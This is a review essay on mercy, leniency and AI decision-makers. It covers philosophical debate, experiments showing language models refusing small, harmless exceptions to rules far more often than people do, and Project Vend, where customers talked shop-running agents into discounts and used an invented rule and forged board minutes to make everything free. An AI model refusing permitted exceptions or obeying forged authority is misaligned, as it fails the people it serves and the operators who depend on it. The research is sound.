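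Perry thinks the important difference is power. To receive mercy, a person must be at someone else's mercy, meaning that the powerful person's choice is effectively limited only by their own will. A US president can refuse a pardon for any reason or none, and the prisoner cannot appeal. A sentencing judge, however, must consider certain factors, and a higher court can correct the result. The same 16-year sentence could therefore be merciful coming from the president but not from the judge.

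Most waivers of benefit debts would not be mercy in this sense either, because staff work under instructions that others can enforce. Murphy's sense of mercy, leniency that the recipient has no claim to, is more useful for asking whether an agency may forgive some debtors and not others.

### Two identical debtors

Suppose Ana and Ben were each overpaid by $1,800, noticed the mistake and kept quiet. Each could repay with some hardship, and neither has grounds for a waiver under the rules or in equity. An official feels sorry for both of them, but forgives Ana's debt and collects Ben's.

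If equity had required forgiveness, Ben could rightly complain that the agency took money it should have let him keep, and this would be true even if Ana did not exist. But since neither of them had a claim to forgiveness, Ben pays only what he owes, and Ana's good luck does not increase that amount.

Ben can answer that he objects to the unequal treatment, not the amount. A public agency should treat like cases alike, even when it gives people something it could have withheld. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, considers two offenders whose cases are the same in every relevant respect but who receive different sentences within the permitted range. He notes that intuitions differ about whether this is a moral defect. He counts it as one for the sake of argument, because the rule of law is meant to restrain arbitrary power.

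Ben's objection is weaker against a private lender, who gives away her own money when she forgives Ana. Officials manage money and powers that belong to the public. For this reason, Alschuler (2020), in *Justice, Mercy, and Equality in Discretionary Criminal Justice Decision Making*, concludes that officials should almost never reduce a just punishment simply to be merciful. By the same reasoning, the official who forgave Ana may have wronged the taxpayers as well as Ben.

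A defender of mercy can point out that the agency could restore equality without forgiving Ben, by collecting from Ana too. That would leave her worse off and Ben no richer, so anyone who values equality only when it helps somebody will see little reason to do it.

That answer is incomplete, because the official's reason for choosing Ana also matters. If he preferred her because of her race or accent, he wronged Ben, even though Ben had no claim to the money. Earlier studies of pardons and sentences give reason to worry about such preferences. If the agency could afford to forgive only one debt and drew lots, Ben had the same chance as Ana, and it is hard to say that anyone wronged him. Ben can therefore claim equal consideration, which an official denies him by forgiving Ana on a whim. If the official has a good reason to forgive her, he has the same reason to forgive Ben.

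Some writers want standards even for pardons, where the law requires none. Larkin (2020), in *Guiding Presidential Clemency Decision Making*, says that the US Justice Department lists relevant factors but does not rank or weight them, so the President must make a subjective judgement of the whole case. He argues for a more objective approach, partly to persuade the public that clemency is open to everyone and not only to the President's friends.

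An AI system that always gives the same output for the same file would treat Ana and Ben alike. It could forgive Ana only by forgiving everyone with a file like hers, so its leniency would amount to a policy.

### Mercy in an algorithm

In *The Compassionate Computer*, Dagan and Baron (2023) argue that algorithms can include mercy in sentencing, and they distinguish two kinds of mercy. "Justice mercy" adjusts a punishment so that it stays proportionate, for example when an offender would suffer unusually in prison. "Pure mercy" departs from justice and is unpredictable. They match these with deductive algorithms, which apply stated rules to the facts, and inductive algorithms, which learn patterns from past cases.

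Suppose a man faces 48 months in prison for fraud. He needs regular dialysis, and the court accepts that this makes each month one and a half times as hard for him as for a healthy prisoner. A sentence of 32 months would then impose the same burden as 48 months normally would. A programmer can write this as a rule, and the program will apply it to every prisoner in the same condition. Justice mercy therefore suits a deductive algorithm, as long as it can be calculated this way.

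Suppose the man's plea in court moves the judge to take off another 12 months, although nothing in it reduces his guilt or makes prison harder for him. This is pure mercy, and no stated rule produces it. An inductive algorithm could learn from thousands of sentences how often judges have made such reductions, and for whom. Dagan and Baron therefore think pure mercy can enter sentencing mainly through such algorithms.

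One objection to the calculation for justice mercy is that somebody has to choose the figure of one and a half. A rich man might say that prison is twice as hard for him because he is used to comfort, and the same formula would halve his sentence. Murphy would add that a proportionate sentence is just and has nothing to do with mercy. Tasioulas, however, sees no difficulty in putting mercy into rules, and gives the example of guidelines that treat an offender's repentance as a ground for leniency.

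Pure mercy is harder to reproduce. Suppose judges took 12 months off the sentence of one in eight defendants like this man. A model trained to predict the average sentence would take 1.5 months off for all eight, which no judge did. A model that chose one of the eight at random would match the judges' overall leniency, but chance would decide who was released early. A model might instead find a fact that reliably distinguished the defendant who received the reduction from the other seven. Officials could then write the leniency down as a rule, and it would no longer fit the definition of pure mercy. In each case, the model would also learn any favouritism in the decisions it was trained on.

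### Whether a machine can show mercy

A lenient outcome can occur without mercy. In one of Perry's examples, a duellist has his sword at his opponent's throat when he remembers that he left the iron on, and he runs off. The opponent survives, but the duellist did not show mercy, because he did not intend to benefit his opponent.

In *Two Puzzles About Mercy*, Markosian (2013) also holds that mercy requires compassion. He considers it a clear case of mercy when a judge who can legally give a thief 5 to 10 years chooses 5 out of compassion. Perry disagrees about this example and about the need for compassion. He cites King Edward III of England, who spared six leading citizens of Calais because his wife begged him to, although he cared nothing for them. Markosian remarks that people disagree about examples of mercy far more than is usual even among philosophers.

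Program code that waives every debt under $250 has no compassion and no intention to benefit anyone. A language model can write sympathetic sentences, but these are poor evidence that it feels anything, because it learned to write them from human writing. Perry's condition about power would also exclude most AI systems, since their operators can overrule them, but it excludes sentencing judges and most benefits staff too. If he is right, an agency that replaces its waiver staff with a machine loses no mercy, because the staff were not showing any. The case for keeping human deciders would then have to rest on something other than their mercy.

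### Judges who could stand in the defendant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people should be judged by someone who could be in their position. Their main example is the criminal jury, where a juror who convicts a defendant could one day stand trial before other jurors. That possibility encourages the thought "there but for the grace of God go I" and makes judgement a form of self-government. Because an AI judge will never face prison, they suggest that the legal system will not be ready for AI judges until AI systems can also stand trial.

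In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) maintain that this argument would hold even if machines became better than human judges by every practical measure. They add that sharing the defendant's vulnerability makes mercy easier, and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle.

However, decision-makers are often unlikely to change places with the people whose cases they decide. A well-paid judge will probably never be charged with selling crack or depend on a benefit payment. People also tend to find it easiest to imagine themselves in the place of someone similar, which may make their leniency less equal. The argument is therefore stronger for juries drawn from the whole population than for professional judges or benefits officials.

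Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. One end might be to stop decision-makers from imposing burdens they would not accept themselves. Legislators could achieve this by setting the AI judge's policy, as long as it also decided their own cases.

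In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that replacing officials' discretion with automated systems can make people freer and more equal, because it reduces the power that some people hold over others. If, as Perry says, only someone at another person's mercy can receive mercy, this argument conflicts directly with the hope for it. A debtor might well rather have a right to a waiver than depend on meeting a kind official. But automation leaves power with whoever writes the system's policy, so the debtor also needs some way to challenge that policy.

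### Reasons, responsibility and outcomes

Tasioulas sets equity and mercy aside and asks whether machines could replace judges even in applying existing law. He starts from a passage in Plato about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves by trial and error and explains nothing, while the other treats free citizens, discusses the illness with them and gets their consent before prescribing anything. Tasioulas thinks a judge should resemble the second doctor, because the rule of law exists mainly to respect people's ability to reason about what to do.

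A good judge gives reasons for a decision, and those reasons must have produced it. Tasioulas describes a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow. Its answers may have been mostly right, but for the wrong reason. A language model can write reasons for refusing a waiver, but they may leave out whatever decided the outcome.

Even a machine that gave its true reasons could not answer for its decision as a judge can. Tasioulas holds that a judge commits to following the law and takes responsibility for the result in each case. The people who design or buy an AI system are responsible for the system as a whole, but they may never have considered the person whose request it refused. He also values the reciprocity of a trial, in which citizen and judge reason about the same law and respond to each other's arguments.

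The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas criticises, takes the opposite view that "what matters is the result, not the process". Volokh thinks it should be enough that an AI judge's written opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do. A recipient who needs $1,800 for rent may well agree, since the waiver is worth the same amount whether a machine or an official grants it.

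The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, whom Tasioulas cites, reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm, even if the human would make more errors. Dhami would choose the algorithm herself. Her report is one researcher's impression of one group, and people who owe money may feel differently. Tasioulas believes the offenders have recognised something valuable, but he leaves open how much accuracy is worth giving up for it.

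Human judges also fall short of this ideal, and their stated reasons may be rationalisations too. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* discusses the legal scholar Vincent Chiao's proposal to compare AI with existing sentencing practice instead of an unrealised ideal. The chapter argues in response that without some ideal, nobody could tell whether a change was an improvement. Tasioulas accepts that the answer may differ from one use of AI to another.

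Volokh's emphasis on results is more convincing when the agency grants a waiver than when it refuses one. A person whose debt is forgiven seldom needs to know why, but one who has to repay may want to know whether anyone considered her telephone call and who is accountable for the decision. In criminal cases, a lenient decision needs reasons too, because the victim may ask why the offender received less than the usual sentence.

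## What language models do when a rule and the circumstances conflict

A decision-maker who departs from a policy only in exceptional cases has to recognise which cases are exceptional. Researchers have tested whether language models can do this, mostly with short written cases in which the circumstances favour an exception to a rule. In most of these tests, the models followed the rule far more strictly than people did, although results for newer models are more mixed.

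### Ten everyday policies

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues wrote ten scenarios, each with a policy and a request that falls outside it. Besides the torn shirt and the welfare family, the scenarios include a university that rejects anyone with an SAT score below 1000, a pizza chain that delivers only within ten miles, and a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake but doesn't want to pay more than $10 for it.

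Each scenario has six levels. In some scenarios, the levels change how far the request falls outside the policy, as when the price of the flour ranges from $10.01 to $25. In others, they change the reason for the request. For example, an airline passenger with an unchangeable ticket wants to fly home early to say goodbye to his father, who is going on holiday in one version and moving to a hospice in another.

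In December 2024, 303 people in the United States answered all ten scenarios online, each at a randomly chosen level, so about 50 people saw any given version. The researchers put the same questions to thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, then compared refusal rates (the share of answers that turned the request down).

Most people (92.3%) bought the flour when it cost one cent too much, and 83.3% would drive through a red light on an otherwise empty road to help someone who had fainted on the pavement ahead. Most (79.1%) would also give food stamps at once to the family one dollar over the income limit, and 72.7% would accept the torn shirt, generally because the customer was not to blame. A smaller majority (59.6%) would deliver a pizza to an address 0.01 miles outside the limit, but 90.6% refused when the address was 15 miles outside.

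At many levels, the models refused almost every time, however small the breach. OpenAI's o1 refused to take back the torn shirt because it was not in its original condition, which is true but ignores that the shirt arrived torn. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

### Changing the instructions

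The researchers first tried to make the models more flexible by telling them how to reason. When they asked GPT-4o to apply an ethical theory, it usually still refused, but for a different reason. When prompted to weigh consequences, it answered that paying $10.01 for the flour might upset the friend, and when prompted to consider virtues, it answered that the extra cent would be a small breach of integrity. Prompting GPT-4o mini to work through its moral reasoning in steps reduced the average difference between its refusal rates and people's only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

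Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, had more success with a prompt about the purpose of the rule. It requires the model to state the user's goal separately from the rule, decide whether the rule is a firm constraint or a soft guideline, and compare the harm of following the rule with the harm of breaking it. In 19 of 20 scenarios, GPT-4o gave the answer Khan had chosen in advance. For example, it bought a laptop that was $1.50 over a $1,500 budget. In the other scenario, it would not switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance, a refusal Khan accepts as a sensible precaution.

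Without the special prompt, GPT-4o already gave Khan's answer in 16 of the 20 scenarios, so the improvement amounts to three scenarios, judged against one person's opinion of the right answer. That baseline is more informative than the improvement. GPT-4o is also one of the models that consistently refused in the ten everyday scenarios, so how rigid a model appears depends heavily on which cases the researcher writes.

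### Training on people's decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues got larger changes from fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each on the survey answers to one scenario. They trained some copies on only a "yes" or "no", and others on answers that also included the person's explanation and averaged about 18 words.

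The researchers measured how far a model was from people by averaging the absolute differences between their refusal rates at each level. A model that always refuses to buy the flour at $10.01 differs from people by 92.3 percentage points, since only 7.7% of them refuse. If it also always refuses to deliver the pizza 15 miles outside the limit, it differs by only 9.4 points on that request, because 90.6% of people refuse too.

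| Version of the model | GPT-4o: average gap from people | Gemini 2.5 Flash: average gap from people |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 points | 37.4 points |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 points | 16.2 points |
| Trained on answers with explanations | 15.9 points | 21.9 points |
| Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 points | 15.8 points |

The researchers conclude that models may need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. The GPT-4o results support this, but Gemini did slightly better when trained on yes-or-no answers alone. The GPT-4o comparison is also uneven because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets. The yes-or-no copies learned from 303 answers in each of four scenarios, and the explanation copies learned from 50 answers in each of five, with the flour scenario only in the second group. Still, the explanations probably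 helped GPT-4o, because the explanation copies came closer to people's decisions despite learning from a sixth as many answers per scenario.

The last row of the table matters most to an agency because it cannot collect training examples for every kind of hardship. A copy that had learned only from answers about flour, for example, also moved closer to people's answers about shirts and pizzas. Oddly, the Gemini copies matched people better on unfamiliar scenarios than on the ones they had trained on. Averaging may explain some of this. If people refuse 60% of the time and two copies refuse 90% and 30% of the time, each copy is 30 points off, but their average is 60%.

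The trained models learned some of people's sense of which breaches are small or excusable, and did not just become more generous in every case. The researchers tested this by comparing the models' refusal rates with people's after shuffling the six levels into every possible order. No shuffled order matched people as well as the true one.

### Sympathy and precedent in court

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago tested models on legal cases that other researchers had already given to US federal judges. In the first test, reported in *Judge AI* (2025), they gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed the original experiment, with 31 judges, around a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The case file came in four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and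 the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent or conflicted with it.

GPT-4o followed precedent whichever outcome it supported, and the portrayal of the defendant hardly affected its decisions. The judges, by contrast, responded more to the defendant's character than to precedent. Law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Lawyers call this approach formalism because it relies on the words of the rule or precedent and gives no weight to sympathy or fairness.

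In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another version told it to consider sympathy. They report that its answers sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

The evidence about the judges is limited because the 31 judges were split among four versions, with about eight for each. About a year later, Posner and Saran repeated a different experiment with GPT-5, this time using 61 federal judges as the comparison group, and published the results as *Silicon Formalism*.

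The case concerns a driver who injures a friend in a car accident. The judge sits in Wyoming or South Dakota and must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies, a question lawyers call choice of law. In some versions the judge must apply a rule, and in others a standard. A typical choice-of-law rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while a typical standard is to apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute. The researchers also varied the location of the accident and how sympathetic the people involved were.

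According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in 100% of cases and the judges did in 52%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. With only two states to choose from, the judges did barely better than guessing.

In scoring the judges at 52%, Posner and Saran counted every departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion it gives rather than misunderstanding the law. The judges followed the law more often when they had a rule to apply, though this difference could be due to chance. Some of their answers were plain mistakes, but in a real court, a judge would usually have a clerk research such a technical question first.

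Posner treats the model's perfect score as a possible weakness. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students are also rigid and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The argument holds only if experience makes judges better and their readiness to depart from the law is part of the improvement. But judges could be better than students at assessing evidence and running a trial, and still be too easily moved by a likeable defendant.

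What a model ignored also matters for decisions about leniency. The models that refused to take back the shirt ignored that it had arrived torn, which affects who ought to pay for it. GPT-4o ignored how sympathetic the war crimes defendant seemed, which has no bearing on whether the lower court followed the law, so its result is weaker evidence of a fault. A benefits agency would likewise want its model to consider the overpaid recipient's telephone call but not her charm, especially since officials have often given leniency unequally.

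### Following the law or doing justice

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether models can give weight to a rule and to fairness at the same time. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced law and justice, but models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave, and those told to decide according to justice disregarded the legal rules.

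Requiring reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models. Their answers also varied much less than people's. Prompts about sympathy and about what judges would do worked slightly better for Katz and Zamir than for Posner and Saran, making the models somewhat less formalist but still far more rigid than people.

An agency that deploys such a model may therefore get very different decisions from the instructions "apply the waiver policy" and "decide what is fair". In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the policy that produced the fewest errors was to depart from the rule only when its result was obviously wrong, and neither instruction expresses that policy. The operator would probably have to describe it explicitly, because the model must follow the rule while keeping the rule's purpose in mind. Khan's prompt, which tells the model to consider how firm the rule is and what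 harm would come from breaking it, is one attempt to do so.

Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* summarises other experiments by Katz, in which people and models decided whether to enforce a contract against someone in difficulty. When the other party faced genuine hardship, people sometimes gave up their rights and even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it described strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct.

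Of these experiments, this one is the closest to forgiving a debt, and the law does not explain the model's strictness. A party to a contract may generally accept less than it is owed, just as the cricket club let the injured woman keep her damages. GPT-4o apparently treated having a right as enough reason to enforce it. But a model that manages a company's contracts would be giving away the company's money if it shared a loss, so the company might reasonably want it to ask first, even if people willingly share losses in an experiment.

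### Newer models

The models in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones. Most of the experiments tested GPT-4o, which is now very old. Current models may refuse at different rates.

Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, tested later models on real criminal cases. They collected 256 finished cases from 18 countries in which the authorities had released recordings or video footage. For every case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments:

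- The recorded judgment gives the court's actual decision.
- The rigid judgment applies the matching statute to the facts and ignores the circumstances.
- The ungrounded judgment argues from the story of the case without proper legal support.

The model receives the evidence, the statutes that might apply and some comparable precedents, but not the outcome. It has to name the charge, choose a type of outcome such as prison or probation, and set a sentence. The researchers then calculate which of the three written judgments its decision is closest to. The distance between two decisions includes a penalty if the types of outcome differ, plus a term for sentence length that is proportional to

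|log(1 + s₁) − log(1 + s₂)|

where s₁ and s₂ are the two sentences. Because of the logarithms, proportional differences count rather than absolute ones. If the court gave 24 months and the rigid judgment gives 60, a model's sentence of 40 months is nearer to the court's in months. But 60 is one and a half times 40, while 40 is about 1.7 times 24, so the formula places the model's sentence closer to the rigid judgment.

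Any decision that is closest to the rigid or the ungrounded judgment counts as a miss. A polarity score then shows which kind of miss is more common:

polarity = (rigid misses − ungrounded misses) / all misses

A score of +1 means that every miss was rigid, and −1 means that every miss was ungrounded. Claude Sonnet 5 had 15 rigid misses and 5 ungrounded ones, so its score is (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5. The table shows numbers of cases out of the 128 test cases, converted from the published percentages. The last three models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights, and the other four are commercial.

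| Model | Closest to the court | Rigid misses | Ungrounded misses | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 | −0.38 |

When the commercial models made errors, they tended towards the statute's default outcome, while the open-weight models tended towards unsupported arguments. The commercial models made few errors of either kind, and ungrounded errors had become especially rare. The counts do not show that the commercial models are more rigid, since GPT-5.6 made seven rigid errors and Gemma made 26.

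The polarity scores of the best models are also very uncertain because they depend on few misses. GPT-5.6's score of 0.75 comes from eight cases, with a margin of error of about ±0.45. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the margin is larger than the score, so the model may have no tendency in either direction. GPT-5.6 was closest to the court, but it still named the wrong charge in 14 of the 128 cases and gave a different sentence from the court's in 19.

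A change in the prompt could reverse the tendency. When Tu and colleagues had Qwen reason formally from the statute to the facts, its misses fell from 58 to 41, and its polarity changed from −0.34 to 0.12. The instruction greatly reduced unsupported arguments but slightly increased rigid errors, from 19 to 23.

Other research suggests that newer models still have trouble with exceptions in some settings. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested models from the GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 families, among others. In each case, a user asks for help getting round a rule they are subject to. In most of the 1,290 cases, the rule is unjust or absurd, comes from someone with no authority to make it, or is valid but should not apply because the user has a compelling reason to break it. In one, a journalist wants to evade an authoritarian government's censors.

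The models refused 75.4% of requests in which the rule did not deserve compliance, yet their answers discussed the reason for not complying with the rule in 57.5% of cases. In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o likewise mentioned the sympathetic facts, but they had no effect on the outcome. For an agency, a model's thoughtful discussion of someone's hardship is therefore poor evidence that the hardship could have changed the decision.

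Caution is easier to defend in these cases than in decisions about leniency, because the user wants to evade someone else's rule and the model has only the user's word for what happened. A model that an agency has authorised to waive debts, by contrast, has permission to make exceptions. The high refusal rate therefore does not show that the same models would refuse to take back a torn shirt.

### Whose answer is right

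Researchers need some idea of the right answer before they can call a model too rigid, and DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues used the answers of ordinary people. This makes good sense for the flour, because the right answer depends on what the friend would want, and people can guess that she would rather spend an extra cent than have no cake. It is also reasonable for the shirt, because the company presumably wrote its policy to stop customers returning shirts they had damaged themselves, and a refusal would not serve that purpose.

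The majority's view is less convincing in the food stamp case. If being one dollar over the limit justifies an exception, the next family can ask for one at two dollars over. The survey respondents also had no budget to protect and no supervisor to answer to. The researchers acknowledge that professionals might follow the policy more closely and that people outside the United States might answer differently.

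Across the six survey results for the shirt, the flour, the red light, the food stamps and the two pizza deliveries, a model that always gave the majority's answer would still differ from people's refusal rates by an average of 20.4 points, because those rates include the minority's answers. A model that refused 27.3% of torn shirts at random would match people perfectly on that question, although customers with identical shirts would get different answers. A model therefore scores best on this measure by reproducing people's disagreements, which few shops or agencies would want.

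The survey rates are also imprecise. With about 50 people per version, a figure such as 72.7% has a standard error of about six points. In the university scenario, people rejected an applicant with an SAT score of 690 more often than one with a score of 490, which is hard to explain except by chance. So small differences between models' gaps may mean little.

Tu and colleagues used the court's recorded decision as their target. That decision at least comes from someone with legal responsibility for the case, but it is only one court's decision. In the 1974 experiment with federal judges, sentences for the same file ranged from 3 to 20 years. A model's output that misses the recorded sentence may therefore match the sentence that another judge, equally entitled to decide the case, would have given.

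GPT-5.6 gave exactly the recorded sentence in 109 of 128 cases. Judges disagree with one another, so this is probably closer agreement than two of them would reach. The supplied statutes and precedents may explain it by narrowing the choice considerably. Some of the cases may also have been in the model's training text, since the recordings were public and some of the cases may have been in the news. The researchers changed the names and withheld the outcomes, but a distinctive set of facts could still be recognisable, in which case the score partly measures memory.

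### Short cases and real files

Most of these experiments use vignettes, descriptions of a few sentences or pages that supply all the relevant facts. The shirt scenario states that the shirt arrived torn, so the model does not have to judge whether this is true. An employee who handles returns may have only the customer's word, a photograph and a record of earlier returns to go on. Vignettes therefore test how a model responds to established facts but not how it determines them, which is much of the work in a real leniency decision.

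JusticeAxis is closer to real case files because it includes recordings. Tu and colleagues also built a system around Qwen in which separate components establish the facts before another decides. It averaged 80.9% across four measures of accuracy with the full evidence, but 56.8% when written descriptions replaced the recordings. Removing the component that supplied experience from comparable cases lowered the average by only 4.5 points. In these cases, poor information about what happened reduced accuracy much more than a lack of guidance on how to weigh it.

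Vignettes may also exaggerate models' rigidity. The ten everyday scenarios give a policy and require a yes or a no, without specifying whether the decider may make exceptions. People infer this from their experience of how shops work, but a model might read the policy as the limit of its authority, which would be reasonable in some jobs. One of GPT-4o's refusals recommended telling the friend about the price of the flour. A real assistant could message her and get a reply within a minute, but the experiment counted the answer as a refusal.

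On the other hand, a vignette makes the exceptional fact hard to miss. The torn shirt takes up much of a very short text, whereas the overpaid recipient's telephone call might be one line in a contact log within a long file. A model that gives such a fact no weight in a vignette is unlikely to do better with a long file.

Testing a model with only one wording of a question is also unreliable. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' interpretations of legal text were unstable and diverged from human judgments. This need not conflict with GPT-5's perfect consistency on choice of law, where the governing rule was given and the answer was fairly clear. But the finding is a reason to test a leniency policy with several descriptions of the same case, and in longer exchanges as well as single questions.

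### Rigid and harsh decisions

In all ten everyday scenarios, following the policy means refusing a request, and making an exception means granting it. The results therefore cannot distinguish a model that follows every rule to the letter from one that tends to refuse requests.

The experiments with judges can, at least in part, separate rigidity from harshness. In the war crimes appeal, precedent supported the lower court's decision in some of the four versions and opposed it in the others, and GPT-4o followed precedent either way. A model with a general preference for severity would have leaned towards the harsher result in all four. The evidence from courts therefore supports rigidity more than harshness. The polarity score in JusticeAxis does not settle the question, because a statute's default outcome can be either heavier or lighter than the sentence the court chose.

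A model that applies rules literally will be lenient whenever the rule calls for it. For example, the waiver rule for overpaid benefits covers the retired man with large savings who noticed the extra money and didn't report it. The model will waive his debt, though many people would probably want him to repay. None of the ten scenarios tests whether models and people differ in cases like his.

That omission also limits what the fine-tuned models could learn. In every training example, the circumstances either justified giving someone more than the policy allowed or failed to justify it. Such a model might treat the telephone call correctly and still never count the retired man's savings against him. An agency that wanted its model to notice both kinds of circumstance would need training examples of both. It would also have to decide whether someone who meets the published conditions for a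 waiver can lose it because of facts the rule does not mention.

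## How persuasion changes the leniency AI systems grant

Models mostly refuse to make exceptions in short written cases, where the person asking for leniency can't argue back. In practice people usually can, and when a model ran a real shop in 2025, customers talked it into giving them discounts and free goods.

### Project Vend

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up the shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The shop had a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic.

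According to Anthropic, staff persuaded Claudius to issue many discount codes, and it then let many other customers use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

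Leniency was only one cause of the shop's losses. Claudius also sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without doing any research, and it did not accept an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and another AI agent, called Seymour Cash, as supervisor. Seymour Cash set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

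Leniency can change form without shrinking, as some invented figures show. Suppose the shop used to give 100 discounts of $5 and 10 refunds of $20, at a total cost of $700. If discounts fall to 20 and refunds rise to 30, the total is still $700. Scholars of sentencing describe a similar movement of discretion from judges to prosecutors. In reality, the shop was also expanding to New York and London, so some of the extra refunds may reflect extra sales.

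Anthropic then let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try both versions of the shop. To Vima republished the account by the Journal's Joanna Stern. The first version was strict while a handful of colleagues used it, but it became less strict after nearly 70 journalists joined. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius before it announced a period of free goods. A colleague then cited an invented company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero.

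The second version, with the supervisor, at first rejected requests for lower prices. The same reporter then produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the supervisor's powers and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the forgery, and everything was free again.

Newer agents may be harder to fool. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs' co-founder now doubts that humans could run the office shop much better. About 25 Fortune journalists tested another of the company's agents, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. This test provides little evidence about discounts, because the journalists had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, and the original Claudius had also refused to order sensitive items.

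### Why the supervisor helped less than the procedures

A second check is useful if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. If a shopkeeper grants 20 out of 100 unjustified requests, a supervisor with the same error rate, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the shopkeeper's, would let through 4 of those 20. A supervisor that approved eight in every nine requests, as Seymour Cash did overall, would let through about 18. The real figure could be higher or lower, because some of the requests Seymour Cash approved presumably deserved approval.

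Anthropic points out that the two agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. A story that persuaded one was therefore likely to persuade the other. The supervisor also received the requests from Claudius, which had often already sided with the customer.

Anthropic attributes much more of the improvement to required procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to look up the price and delivery time before quoting either. The prices it quoted were higher and the delivery times longer, but both were more realistic. A customer who can influence how an agent judges a request still can't change the wholesale price.

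Project Vend was not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reads the company's chart as showing steady weekly profits from October 2025. By then the shop had newer models, better instructions and a record of what each item had cost. Anthropic also says its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

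*Concordat* (2026) tested customer-service agents that needed a customer's explicit agreement before changing anything. When simulated customers pressured them, an ordinary agent using Anthropic's Haiku model broke this rule in 29 of 128 runs, and one using GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. When the software instead withheld the tools for making changes until the customer had said yes, the agents made no unconfirmed changes.

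Neither design broke the rule with cooperative customers, so a test without pressure would have missed the difference between them. However, software cannot check whether repaying a debt would be unfair as easily as it can check whether a customer has agreed to something. A procedure for waivers can only make sure that the agent looks up the relevant records before it answers.

### Three explanations for giving way

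A shop assistant who refuses to take back a torn shirt seems to behave very differently from one who gives away tungsten cubes. One explanation for the difference is that the short cases included a policy and the shop had none. Claudius's original instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to generate profits by stocking popular products. A discount for one customer does not clearly conflict with that goal, and Claudius had no rule about discounts, so strictly speaking it was not making exceptions.

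Another explanation is the length of the conversation. The model answered one question in the short cases, whereas the Journal's reporters could keep trying for hours. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals as it filled up its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful made them act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This could explain both results. A model trained to satisfy whoever is talking to it might follow the policy in the short cases, where it was answering the person who had supplied the policy and the customer was only a character in the text. In the shop, it was answering the customer, so it might give in to them.

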